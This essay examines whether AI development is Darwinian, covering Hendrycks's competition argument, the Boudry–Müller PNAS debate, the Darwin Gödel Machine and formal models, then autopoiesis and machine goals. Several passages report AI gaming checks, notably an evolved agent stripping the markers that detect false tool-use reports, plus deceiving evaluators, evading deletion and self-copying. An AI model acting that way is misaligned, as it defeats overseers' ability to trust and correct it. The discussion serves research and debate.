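Tom Ray started Tierra and left its programs to compete, but people influence nearly everything that happens to a commercial AI system. Engineers decide what to train, managers decide what to release, and customers decide what is worth paying for. Systems still vary, some spread further than others, and new ones resemble old ones, so AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. That alone is little guide to how the machines will turn out, because the same conditions apply to dachshunds, which people bred, and to rats, which evolved alongside people against people's wishes.

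### What would count as an individual

Whether the conditions hold depends on what counts as a member of the population. A member could be a model, which is a file of weights that may have thousands of copies running at once. It could also be an agent, which is a model plus its instructions, tools and any notes it keeps from earlier work, or something larger, such as a company's product line. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers whether people and AI might together form a new kind of individual.

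| Possible individual | How copying happens | Where differences come from | What fitness would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of weights | Someone duplicates the file | Almost nowhere, since the copies are identical | Number of copies in use |
| A modified version of a downloadable model | A user duplicates the file and trains it further | The extra training, or a merger with another model | Further versions that users build on it |
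| An agent | A person or program duplicates its code, instructions and notes | Edits to any of these | How often people run or adapt it |
| A product line | A company trains a successor | New designs, data and training methods | Sales, which pay for another successor |

A file of weights is a poor candidate for evolution because exact copying leaves no differences for selection to act on. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, observes that heritable variation does not occur naturally in modern AI systems, since training pulls a group of models towards the same solution. Kruijssen had to add random changes, and in simple simulated tasks the altered group then contained the best model after about 80% of changes in conditions.

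The comparison with evolution or breeding fits modified versions of downloadable models much better than it fits successive commercial products. Anyone can train a downloadable model on new material and publish the result, and other users then build on the versions they like. GPT-5, by contrast, resembles GPT-4 because one company made both and reused what it had learned, much as next year's car resembles this year's.

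Fitness, which is easily confused with quality, means contribution to later generations. A mediocre model that thousands of hobbyists modify can therefore be much fitter than a brilliant one that its developer shelves.

### The argument from competition

The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day rule the world. The most influential modern version of this idea is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

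Hendrycks illustrates the process with two companies, one that tells its AI agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable. Rivals copy it or lose business. After months without an error, managers remove human checks to save money, and eventually AIs design the next generation of AIs. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and a developer can't prevent it by building a considerate agent, because less considerate agents will outcompete that agent.

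*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls any trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors counts as selfish, whether or not it has anything like a motive. This broad definition makes the prediction more likely to come true but also less alarming, because it covers, to a small degree, ordinary tools such as a spreadsheet that nobody in the office can check anymore.

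Hendrycks also expects AI evolution to be very fast. Programs might modify themselves thousands of times an hour, which would allow millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. But selection can't work faster than differences in success appear. A company may need a year to discover whether a ruthless sales agent brings in more than it costs in fines, even if the agent can copy itself quickly. The higher figures are plausible only where a computer can score the results, and in those cases a person has usually decided how to score them.

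### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Godfrey-Smith places populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how accurately individuals are reproduced, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in design, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Most animal and plant populations are clearly Darwinian. Empires are marginal cases because, although some grow more than others, they have no definite offspring.

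AI looks marginal on several of these dimensions. Cells copy DNA accurately, with at most about one error per ten billion letters, but this still leaves some random variation. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be in AI. Developers often make large changes at once, and they borrow improvements from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight. Engineers have some idea what a change will do before they make it, and people choose which systems to develop further.

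The last point makes AI look domesticated. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates. Breeding can produce the opposite of selfish traits. Most dogs are now friendly because owners have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. But breeding can also produce fighting dogs. Being domesticated does not make something safe, since even a military drone would count as domesticated if its designers controlled every new version.

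Boudry and Friederich rightly accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions halfway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's conditions, which breeding also meets, to argue that natural selection applies to AI, but he relies on wild animals, whose evolution was blind, to argue that it produces selfishness. In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring the difference between breeding and blind evolution by saying that it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is a fair reply to someone who denies that breeding is selection, but it doesn't help to predict what the selection will produce.

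Boudry and Friederich's argument is less certain when applied to markets, where thousands of separate choices can lead to something nobody chose. They reply that even ruthless competition between companies is not blind selection, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become very safe. However, passengers notice crashes, and investigators can usually find the cause, so the comparison holds only to the extent that people can notice when an AI has gone wrong.

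They agree with Hendrycks in one case, where AIs have "gone feral" and copy themselves without supervision while competing for computing time and money. Selection could then favour whatever helped them survive and spread. Even then, evolution would not necessarily be blind, because sufficiently capable AIs might plan their own successors.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) about evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control weakens. This resembles the distinction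 between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and colleagues find it much less reassuring.

Their main reason is that AI developers are breeding for intelligence. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they point out that farmers selected for traits that didn't make animals harder to control, such as higher milk yield. A more intelligent AI, however, may be better at deceiving the people who test it.

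They also argue that any imperfect attempt at control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose a million unwanted copies of a program are running, and 1,000 of them have a feature that helps them avoid deletion. If a purge removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, 999 ordinary copies and 500 evasive ones remain, and the evasive share has risen from 0.1% to about a third. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. This does not require much intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any.

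Boudry gives the fullest answer in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he condensed into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. He denies that current methods are bringing blind selection close, though he agrees that feral AI would be dangerous and supports measures against it. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he also shares the trio's view that the debate about AI risk pays too much attention to the threshold of human-level intelligence.

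He argues that greater ability need not make a machine harder to control, because people have been selecting better chess programs for decades and the programs are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this example shows little about controlling an agent that can write software and send messages.

Boudry does better on who the breeders are. Müller and colleagues had objected that nobody is in charge of downloadable models, which users, hobbyists and competitors copy and modify for their own purposes. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders. People who want different things will select for different traits in AI, which makes it less likely that every lineage will become selfish. If some users breed AIs for fraud, the harm comes from those users' intentions, not from blind evolution. This is a good answer to the claim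 that selection has already become blind. But a single company can withdraw a bad model, whereas nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so having many breeders weakens control even if all of them are human.

His account also leaves little room for what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to. Boudry describes today's AIs as obedient and helpful, sometimes annoyingly sycophantic. Presumably nobody set out to breed flattery. People gave higher ratings to answers that pleased them, and training strengthened whatever had earned those ratings. Human control over reproduction thus helped to cause an unwanted trait.

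In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle, arguing that regulators shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They also argued that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Some arithmetic supports this second argument. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, and a popular system could reach its millionth use within a day. They cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without instruction or permission. They think such copying could lead to the ecosystem scenario, though they don't regard it as evolution.

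In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that precaution also does harm. Opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, left children blind who could have kept their sight. He also pointed out that breeders have always selected by outward traits and knew nothing about genes until recently. That is true, but a hidden flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, so it can harm many more people at once than a dog with a hidden flaw can.

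The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry holds that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. He also argues that laboratories train deceptive behaviour away when they find it. Although this selects against the deception they find, selection would still favour deception they miss if the deceptive systems scored higher.

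Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, tried to make the dispute measurable. They would have assessors check a system for five properties:

- it can create new instances of itself;
- its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- something changes them, such as rewriting or further training;
- some variants do better than others, by any standard from test scores to evading deletion;
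- it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of descent, as kennel clubs do for dogs, and could not release a system that buys its own computing power or deploys itself unsupervised. The list is useful because an auditor could apply it without settling what evolution is. But it counts both tests designed by people and the evasion of deletion as selection pressures. An auditor could therefore use it to establish that a system has everything it needs to evolve, but not whether anyone controls the direction, which is what Boudry and his critics disagree about.

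### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides cite the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had imagined a "Gödel machine" that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces proof with trial and error.

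The researchers began with one coding agent, made of a language model and a small program that let the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examined records of its own failures, proposed a new feature, and wrote it into a copy of its code. The researchers' software then tested the new agent on programming tasks. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive.

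An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, so the search doesn't concentrate on a few early winners. The chance never falls to zero, so a mediocre agent may have an important descendant much later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the researchers removed the archive or kept the agent that made the changes from being improved. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold: the agents' code varies, offspring inherit it, and agents with better scores have more offspring.

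The language model never changed, however. Evolution changed only the program around it, producing better editing tools and ways of handling long texts. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests, wrote the rule for picking parents, and prevented the agents from changing that rule. Boudry seems right that this system is a breeding programme, because an agent that was bad at programming but good at spreading would have had no advantage. Müller and colleagues, though, think that systems like this are gradually becoming an ecosystem.

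Even so, one descendant got a perfect score in a way that nobody wanted. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that, in a test for agents that falsely claim to have used a tool, this agent removed the markers used to detect false reports and left the reports themselves unchanged. The breeders had complete control of reproduction and still selected for the wrong thing, even though the agents had no feral stage and no desire to survive.

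*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose whole line of descendants does well. In some related systems, people set less in advance. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If a system could also rewrite the test that determines which versions survive, its makers would no longer be breeding it in any useful sense.

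### How AI evolution could differ from Darwin's

A modified model can keep everything its predecessor learned, as if a blacksmith's children inherited the strong arms their father developed at work. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who wrote before Darwin, thought that living things did inherit acquired traits in this way. AI developers also have the advantages Tyler listed for engineers in general, including deliberate design and borrowing from unrelated sources. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this borrowing with the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species. An AI that needed an ability might likewise find existing code for it and add that code to itself.

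Müller and colleagues think these differences make AI evolution more dangerous because it will be faster. Boudry and Friederich think the differences make it less Darwinian. Both can be true. The more AI systems improve through design and borrowing, the less of that improvement comes from selection, so the biology of selfish animals becomes a poorer guide to them even as they change more quickly.

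In April 2026 the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris published a mathematical theory of AIs that design their own successors. The statistician Ronald Fisher had shown that in ordinary biology, without mutation, a population's average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half a population has one offspring each and the other half has three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. But Fisher's theorem fails when offspring differ greatly from their parents, as a redesigned AI might.

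Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, therefore describes evolution as a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier program. People give each program *m* an amount of computing, *f*ₘ, which is its fitness. The program then designs successor *n* with probability *Q*ₙₘ. If *y*ₙ(*t*) is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, then

*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*).

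People control *f* but not *Q*. Fitness need not increase in this model, because every program might design a successor slightly worse than itself.

Harris's main result also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which from then on reproduces only itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest fitness of any reachable program, because locked copies prevent the population from losing its gains and small advantages compound. If one group grows 1.9-fold per generation and another grows 1.8-fold, the ratio of the first group's size to the second's increases about 220-fold in 100 generations.

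This is a problem if evaluators can be fooled. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of what it earns by real ability and what it earns by deceiving human judges. The highest total then requires the most of both, so evolution maximises deception along with ability. Boudry and Friederich had suggested that AIs would deceive their breeders only if the AIs were already selfish, which would make the argument circular. Among Harris's programs, deception spreads because it earns rewards, whether or not the programs are selfish.

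Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling people but not the reward for exploiting the test, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's false perfect score shows. Harris's model also assumes that ability and deception evolve independently and add together. It leaves out communication between AIs, changes of strategy in response to people, and borrowing between lineages, which is one of the main ways AI differs from wildlife.

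Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao's model, from November 2026, concerns speed. Individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only those who chose the successful one reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches that action's chance of success. If an action succeeds with probability *p* and a share *f* choose it, the growth lost per generation is

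*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

In the main example, the probability changes from 0.4 to 0.6. Nearly everyone still behaves as if it were 0.4, which costs them about 8% of their growth per generation. Only one individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour. The model compares three ways of removing 99% of the loss:

| Kind of evolution | What changes behaviour | Average number of generations |
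|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The few well-adapted individuals outbreed the rest | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Each generation also learns a tenth of what remains to be learned, and passes it on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Each generation also tries one new variant before it learns | 6.2 |

The Lamarckian figure follows from the loss being roughly proportional to the square of the remaining error. Cutting the error by a tenth leaves 81% of the loss, so 22 such cuts leave just under 1% (0.81^22 ≈ 0.0097).

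This ranking follows partly from the model's assumptions that learning and new variants always move behaviour in the right direction, and that selection acts without mutations. If each generation learned less than about 8% of what remained to be learned, Darwinian selection would be faster than Lamarckian learning in the long run. The model also counts generations, which may take different amounts of time and resources.

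Its result about mistaken targets may be more important. If the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, agents approach it as quickly as they would the right one, and their scores improve as they do. Trying more variants gets them there sooner. Natural selection eventually corrects the population in this model because the lineage with the right behaviour outbreeds the other, though this can be very slow if the error is small. But the "right" behaviour here is whichever reproduces best. Hendrycks fears that this behaviour will be bad for people, in which case the same correction would favour it.

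### Evolution without breeders

In a 2010 New York Times essay, *The Third Replicator*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore argued that a new replicator, or thing that gets copied, appears once machines copy, vary and select digital information without people. Genes were the first replicator on Earth, and memes, Richard Dawkins's name for ideas and habits that spread by imitation, were the second. Blackmore has suggested that the thing to watch may be the information rather than the AI system. A turn of phrase could qualify as a replicator without any model having to reproduce itself. Language models write text that ends up on web pages, developers collect those pages to train new models, and the new models repeat some of the phrases.

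Boudry and Friederich's test also applies here. They think treating ideas as "selfish" helps when people pass them on without much thought, but not when people choose them deliberately. Developers still do some of the selecting when they filter their training data, but nobody examines every phrase. Blackmore's third replicator may therefore be the part of AI where selection is already closest to blind, though it is quite different from a population of machines competing for resources.

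AI systems that evolved independently of people would need bodies as well as programs. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve into humanity's successors until they replicate completely without human help, and keep getting better at it. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, two writers on AI risk, argue that once machines ran their own mines and factories, their parts would vary as well as their code, through wear, manufacturing faults and redesign. Parts whose effects helped to keep them in production would become more common, whatever goals the software had. Over a long time, the machines would reshape their surroundings to suit silicon and metal, which tolerate conditions that people don't. Landry and Ellen think careful programming could not prevent this, because no control system can predict every effect that its own hardware has on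 the world.

*Robot Evolution* points out that evolving physical robots could do serious harm even with only the intelligence of animals, especially if large numbers of them cooperated as ants do.

Yudkowsky had objected to a similar idea in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Selection needs errors that offspring inherit. A designer could encrypt a machine's building instructions so that one wrong digit would scramble all of them, and give every new machine the original instructions rather than a description of its parent. A badly made part would then not be copied into later machines. This objection is strong for machines that copy one fixed design. Landry and Ellen could answer that machines facing a changing world would have to revise their designs, and that each revision would introduce new variation. But the machines could test revisions before adopting them, as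 engineers do now, and selection would no longer be blind.

*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that domestication often leaves organisms less able to live without people, yet many have returned to the wild. They could do so because they had never lost the ability to feed themselves and reproduce. AI systems have never had that ability in the physical world, where they depend on chips and electricity that people supply.

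## Whether goals and understanding require a self-maintaining body

A feral pig finds its own food, heals its wounds and replaces its worn-out cells. No AI system does anything comparable. Several biologists and philosophers think that a system that doesn't maintain itself can't have goals of its own, that nothing can matter to it, and that it can only imitate intelligence.

### How a cell makes itself

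The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis in the early 1970s. They thought biologists had focused so much on species and evolution that they had neglected what makes an individual organism alive. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) defines a self-producing system as a network of processes that makes components, which in turn keep the network running and mark it off from its surroundings. A car is not self-producing, because its pistons and tyres are made in factories by processes separate from the running of the car.

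Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, argue that the idea of self-production doesn't make clear how a cell differs from a nonliving cycle such as the water cycle. They propose a more exact account based on constraints. A constraint affects how a process goes but isn't changed by it over the time the process takes. An enzyme, for example, is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction and has its original shape again when the reaction is over.

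Over longer periods enzymes decay, so something has to replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second guides the process that makes or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed if:

- every member depends directly on at least one other member;
- every member helps to make or maintain at least one other member;
- the set doesn't divide into two separate closed sets.

The water cycle fails this test. Clouds and rivers are the material that the cycle transforms, and the things that guide it, such as the Sun and the ground, exist independently of it. A cell passes, as a few of its parts show:

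| Part | What it does | What makes it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | Speed up the reactions that supply energy and materials | Ribosomes | The reactions become far too slow to keep the cell going |
| Ribosomes | Join amino acids into proteins | Enzymes make their RNA, and older ribosomes make their proteins | Nothing replaces the proteins that decay |
| Messenger RNA | Sets the order of the amino acids | Enzymes copy it from DNA | Ribosomes have no sequence to follow |
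| Membrane, with its pumps and channels | Controls what enters and leaves | Enzymes make its fats, and ribosomes make its proteins | The fluid inside changes, and new proteins stop folding properly |

The antibiotic tetracycline blocks bacterial ribosomes. The cell's existing enzymes keep working, so its chemistry doesn't stop at once. But if the block lasts, enzymes and membrane pumps decay without replacement, and the cell runs short of nutrients and energy and eventually can't rebuild its ribosomes either.

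A cell's constraints are "closed" in the sense that the parts that organise its chemistry also depend on one another, though the cell still needs food from outside to survive. A data centre is partly similar, because its cooling system protects the chips and software on the chips controls the cooling, but the chips don't make or repair the pumps. Montévil and Mossio point out that a computer's components, unlike a cell's, don't disintegrate when they are separated.

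Montévil and Mossio imagine a group in which some people hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks keep one another alive, so the group might count as a single self-producing system if the definition did not include the word "directly". That word excludes the group because the meat has to pass through the cooks' hands before it sustains anyone. The philosopher Justin Garson argued in 2017 that accounts of this kind are too inclusive. Rider, in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, answers that the theory is a deliberately general model, which biologists can adapt to particular cases. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a tool for biologists, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the theory to draw a sharp line between things that can have goals and things that can't.

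### From staying alive to having goals

Maturana and Varela held that purposes belong to an observer's description of a machine or an animal. They did not think that self-production gave organisms purposes. Varela changed his mind in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber. Barrett finds that this paper and the work that followed it made purpose central to the theory without settling what it is for something to have value.

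Jaeger builds on this later version. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism is always breaking down, and exists only because its own activity keeps rebuilding it.
2. That activity can therefore succeed or fail, and going on existing is a goal that nobody assigned.
3. To reach this goal an organism has to act in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food.
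4. Food is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks.
5. A program does nothing to keep itself in existence. People can store it, erase it and load it again, and people choose the target it works towards.
6. Nothing is good or bad for the program, so it can imitate an agent but can't be one.

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) support the step from self-maintenance to goals. They argue that purpose is a real feature of organisms because the effects of an organism's activity help explain why it still exists. For instance, a heart pumps blood, which is one reason the animal, and so the heart, still exists.

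Jaeger says much the same about understanding. In a cell, a stretch of DNA has meaning because the cell turns it into proteins, including the enzymes that read DNA. The code and the machinery make each other, whereas engineers keep the two separate in a computer. Jaeger thinks this is why a program's symbols relate only to other symbols until a person reads the output or an engineer attaches a camera or a motor. He wants to rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry".

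He accepts that a program can imitate self-production itself. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, had already presented a computer model of a minimal self-producing system. But the model did not make the computer it ran on, and Jaeger thinks that a machine would have to generate its own hardware to be in the position of a cell. (He also doubts that any simulation of an organism could be complete, which is a separate claim.)

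The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein reach a similar conclusion by considering illness. An animal can be ill, but a rock can't, because only the animal has a condition it needs to maintain. A broken computer has failed only by the standards of the people who wanted it to work. This distinction is perhaps the clearest way to explain why Jaeger thinks things can be good or bad for a bacterium. Soto and Sonnenschein also claim that living functions are inseparable from the materials that perform them, whereas a hammer can be made of almost anything hard. Maturana and Varela disagreed. They thought any components could form a living system if they stood in the right relations, and they called it nonsense to fear that people might design one. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, give materials a larger part in the theory and argue that self-production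 necessarily involves instability, though materials other than proteins can be unstable too.

Denis and Raymond Noble offer a different test of agency in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*. They argue that agents make creative use of chance. When an unfamiliar germ enters the body, certain immune cells greatly increase the mutation rate in the stretch of DNA that shapes their antibodies, and the body then makes more of the cells whose antibodies fit the germ. The Nobles suggest that organisms make choices in much the same way, using chance to generate options and keeping one that fits the problem. They compare this to poker rather than chess, because the rules are uncertain and each player has to anticipate the others.

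The poker example is weak because in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, partly by varying its play at random so that they couldn't read it. AlphaEvolve also produces many variants and keeps the ones that work. The Nobles would reply that programmers put the randomness into these systems, whereas organisms use chance at every level, from single molecules to social life. They don't rule out a machine doing the same, but they say it would be difficult and that such a machine might count as alive.

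Their reply, like Jaeger's remark about targets, assumes that a goal isn't a machine's own if people supplied it. That can't be right as it stands. Suppose chemists built a bacterium from scratch to make insulin. It would serve their purpose, but it would also keep itself alive, so by Jaeger's account it would have a goal of its own. Organisms didn't choose their basic goals either. Evolution supplied them, and sometimes they conflict with the organism's survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal, for example, usually dies. Jaeger allows for such cases and explains most of them by the benefit to relatives, but that explanation depends on the history of the bee's lineage, not on how the bee maintains itself.

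The claim about stakes does hold up, because a bacterium dies if it fails to find food, whereas losing a game leaves a chess program unchanged.

### What it takes to have a need

A thermostat keeps a room at about 20 degrees, but it isn't harmed if the heating breaks down. The homeostat, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in 1948, used much more elaborate feedback. It had four linked electrical units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. When a needle strayed too far, a switch changed the unit's settings at random until all the needles settled. The homeostat could recover even after someone reversed part of its wiring. Like the thermostat, though, it gained nothing from reaching the state it maintained.

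Maturana and Varela also described organisms as feedback systems, but a cell holds its own organisation constant and ceases to exist if it fails. Self-production alone seems insufficient, though. Thompson (2011) follows the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo in adding "adaptivity", the ability to monitor whether conditions are getting better or worse for self-production and to respond. A cell without this ability would burn whatever sugar reached it, but nothing in the cell would register that more sugar was better than less. On this account, something has a need when its existence depends on the outcome and it has feedback about how things are going. Engineers have been building that kind of feedback since long before Ashby.

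The other ingredient is less clear-cut than Jaeger makes it sound. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, and it is gone once it goes out, but hardly anyone thinks it has goals. Jaeger excludes flames because they don't build the structures that guide them, though Mossio and Bich say the status of such simple self-sustaining systems remains controversial. Storage poses the opposite problem for him. Laboratories freeze bacteria and human embryos for years, and many are alive when they thaw, even though their cells did nothing to maintain themselves while frozen. If a frozen embryo can become a person with needs, being able to store and reload a program doesn't show that it has no needs while it runs.

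A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but only because the manufacturer chose a threshold. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese argues that a robot with needs of its own would need both adaptivity and "constitutive autonomy", which means roughly that it has to produce and maintain its own identity.

Guckelsberger and Salge suggest that a robot could come closer to meeting them by maximising its "empowerment", a measure of how much difference its actions can make to what it senses afterwards. If *A* is the robot's action and *S* is what its sensors later register, empowerment is the greatest amount of information that *A* can carry about *S*:

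*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. When each action has a certain outcome, *E* is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes. Take a robot that can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions, and that can sense its position. In the middle of a room it has five possible outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner two of the moves fail, which leaves three outcomes and 1.6 bits. With a flat battery it has one outcome and 0 bits.

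A robot that maximised this quantity, and could predict far enough ahead, would recharge in time and stay away from the stairs without anyone giving it a list of dangers. That is an advance on the vacuum cleaner, but the robot still doesn't make or repair itself. After its battery runs down, it is more like a frozen embryo than a dead animal, because it can be started again.

To go further, a robot would have to make its own parts and the tools for making them. Jaeger thinks this would require a new kind of computer and much more flexible materials than engineers have, and he predicts that artificial general intelligence, if it ever comes, will come from a biology laboratory. Mossio and Bich consider closure outside biology highly unlikely. These are judgements about how hard closure would be to achieve. Its definition doesn't mention cells, and a group of factories that made and repaired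 one another's machinery, like those Landry and Ellen describe, might satisfy it.

Living hardware doesn't automatically have the goals its designers want. The neurons that Cortical Labs taught to play Pong maintain themselves as any cells do, but the goal of hitting the ball came from the researchers.

### Solving problems without needs

Even if Jaeger is right that present machines have no goals of their own, this would matter to Price's prediction only if it limited what they can do. A heat-seeking missile can follow a turning aircraft without having any stake in reaching it. Froese thinks machines without needs are poor models of living minds, but grants that this might not matter from an engineer's point of view.

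Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, claims that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence and are also the right standard for measuring it. Artificial systems would require some equivalent of these needs, and Deery thinks it is unclear how anyone could supply one. Deery concludes only that machines can't currently be intelligent in anything like the way evolved species are. A machine could be intelligent in some quite different way and still outdo people at controlling an environment.

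Jaeger does have an argument about performance. Real situations don't come with a list of relevant facts, so before anyone can search for a solution, they have to decide which features to consider. If they make that decision by another search, they first have to decide what to consider in that search, and so on without end. Jaeger thinks organisms escape this regress because their needs make some things relevant from the start. In his view, a program avoids it only because people have already defined the small world it works in, and he expects the program to fail outside that world.

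Bacteria, Jaeger's own example, suggest another explanation. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and ignores some that it can. Its receptors respond to particular molecules, and they usually lead it to food because bacteria with worse receptors left fewer descendants. Selection has already determined, imperfectly, which chemicals a bacterium responds to, so the bacterium doesn't work out what is relevant by consulting its needs. Training can do something similar for a neural network by strengthening its response to whatever features helped it to succeed, though the network will also sometimes respond to the wrong thing.

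The same goes for understanding, at least in the sense that affects behaviour. When a self-driving car detects a pedestrian, a state in its computer changes because a person is in the road, and the car brakes because of that change. Engineers built the link between that state and the person, but the link works regardless of who built it. Jaeger also wrote in 2023 that a purely formal system has no double meanings, but chatbots explain puns fairly well. He can call this mimicry, but only performance counts under Price's test.

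He also listed intricate mathematical proofs among the tasks at which algorithms beat people, so OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is not evidence against him. Epoch AI's trials of less clearly defined work are more useful. The models had difficulty picking out key findings, which looks very much like trouble with relevance. But the best average score rose sharply within a month, and the newer model had no body either. Much of what held the earlier model back was therefore something other than a lack of needs.

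Epoch's staff chose the tasks, and nobody tested whether a model would find worthwhile work without being asked. Bodily needs may help most with this. Hunger returns every day and keeps an animal busy for years without instructions. A person can give a machine a standing instruction, but the machine must keep interpreting it sensibly as circumstances change, and the trials provide little evidence about whether it can.

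### Intelligence by degrees

The biologist Michael Levin, who studies how bodies grow and regenerate, rejects the idea that a single line separates real agents from imitations. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) start from a definition of intelligence attributed to the psychologist William James: "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". They define a goal as a state that a system tends to reach and return to, whether or not it is aware of this. A thermostat has a goal in this sense but almost no variety of means, so it ranks near the bottom of the scale of intelligence.

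Newts and tadpoles have coped with experimental changes that evolution had not prepared them for. In a cross-section of a newt's kidney, eight to ten cells normally form each small tube. When experimenters enlarged the cells, fewer of them joined up, and when the cells were enormous, a single one bent around itself to make the same tube. Tadpoles with eyes grafted onto their tails could still learn from what they saw, even though the eyes were connected to the spinal cord and not to the brain.

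Pezzulo and Levin compare systems by their "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium's might cover the concentration of sugar nearby over the next few minutes, while a person can work to stabilise world food prices in the next century. The scale also applies to machines, and Pezzulo and Levin report that even simple sorting algorithms can work around defects in ways nobody programmed. They don't count every program as intelligent. They argue that we should test a system's intelligence by putting obstacles in its path and seeing whether it reaches its goal by another route.

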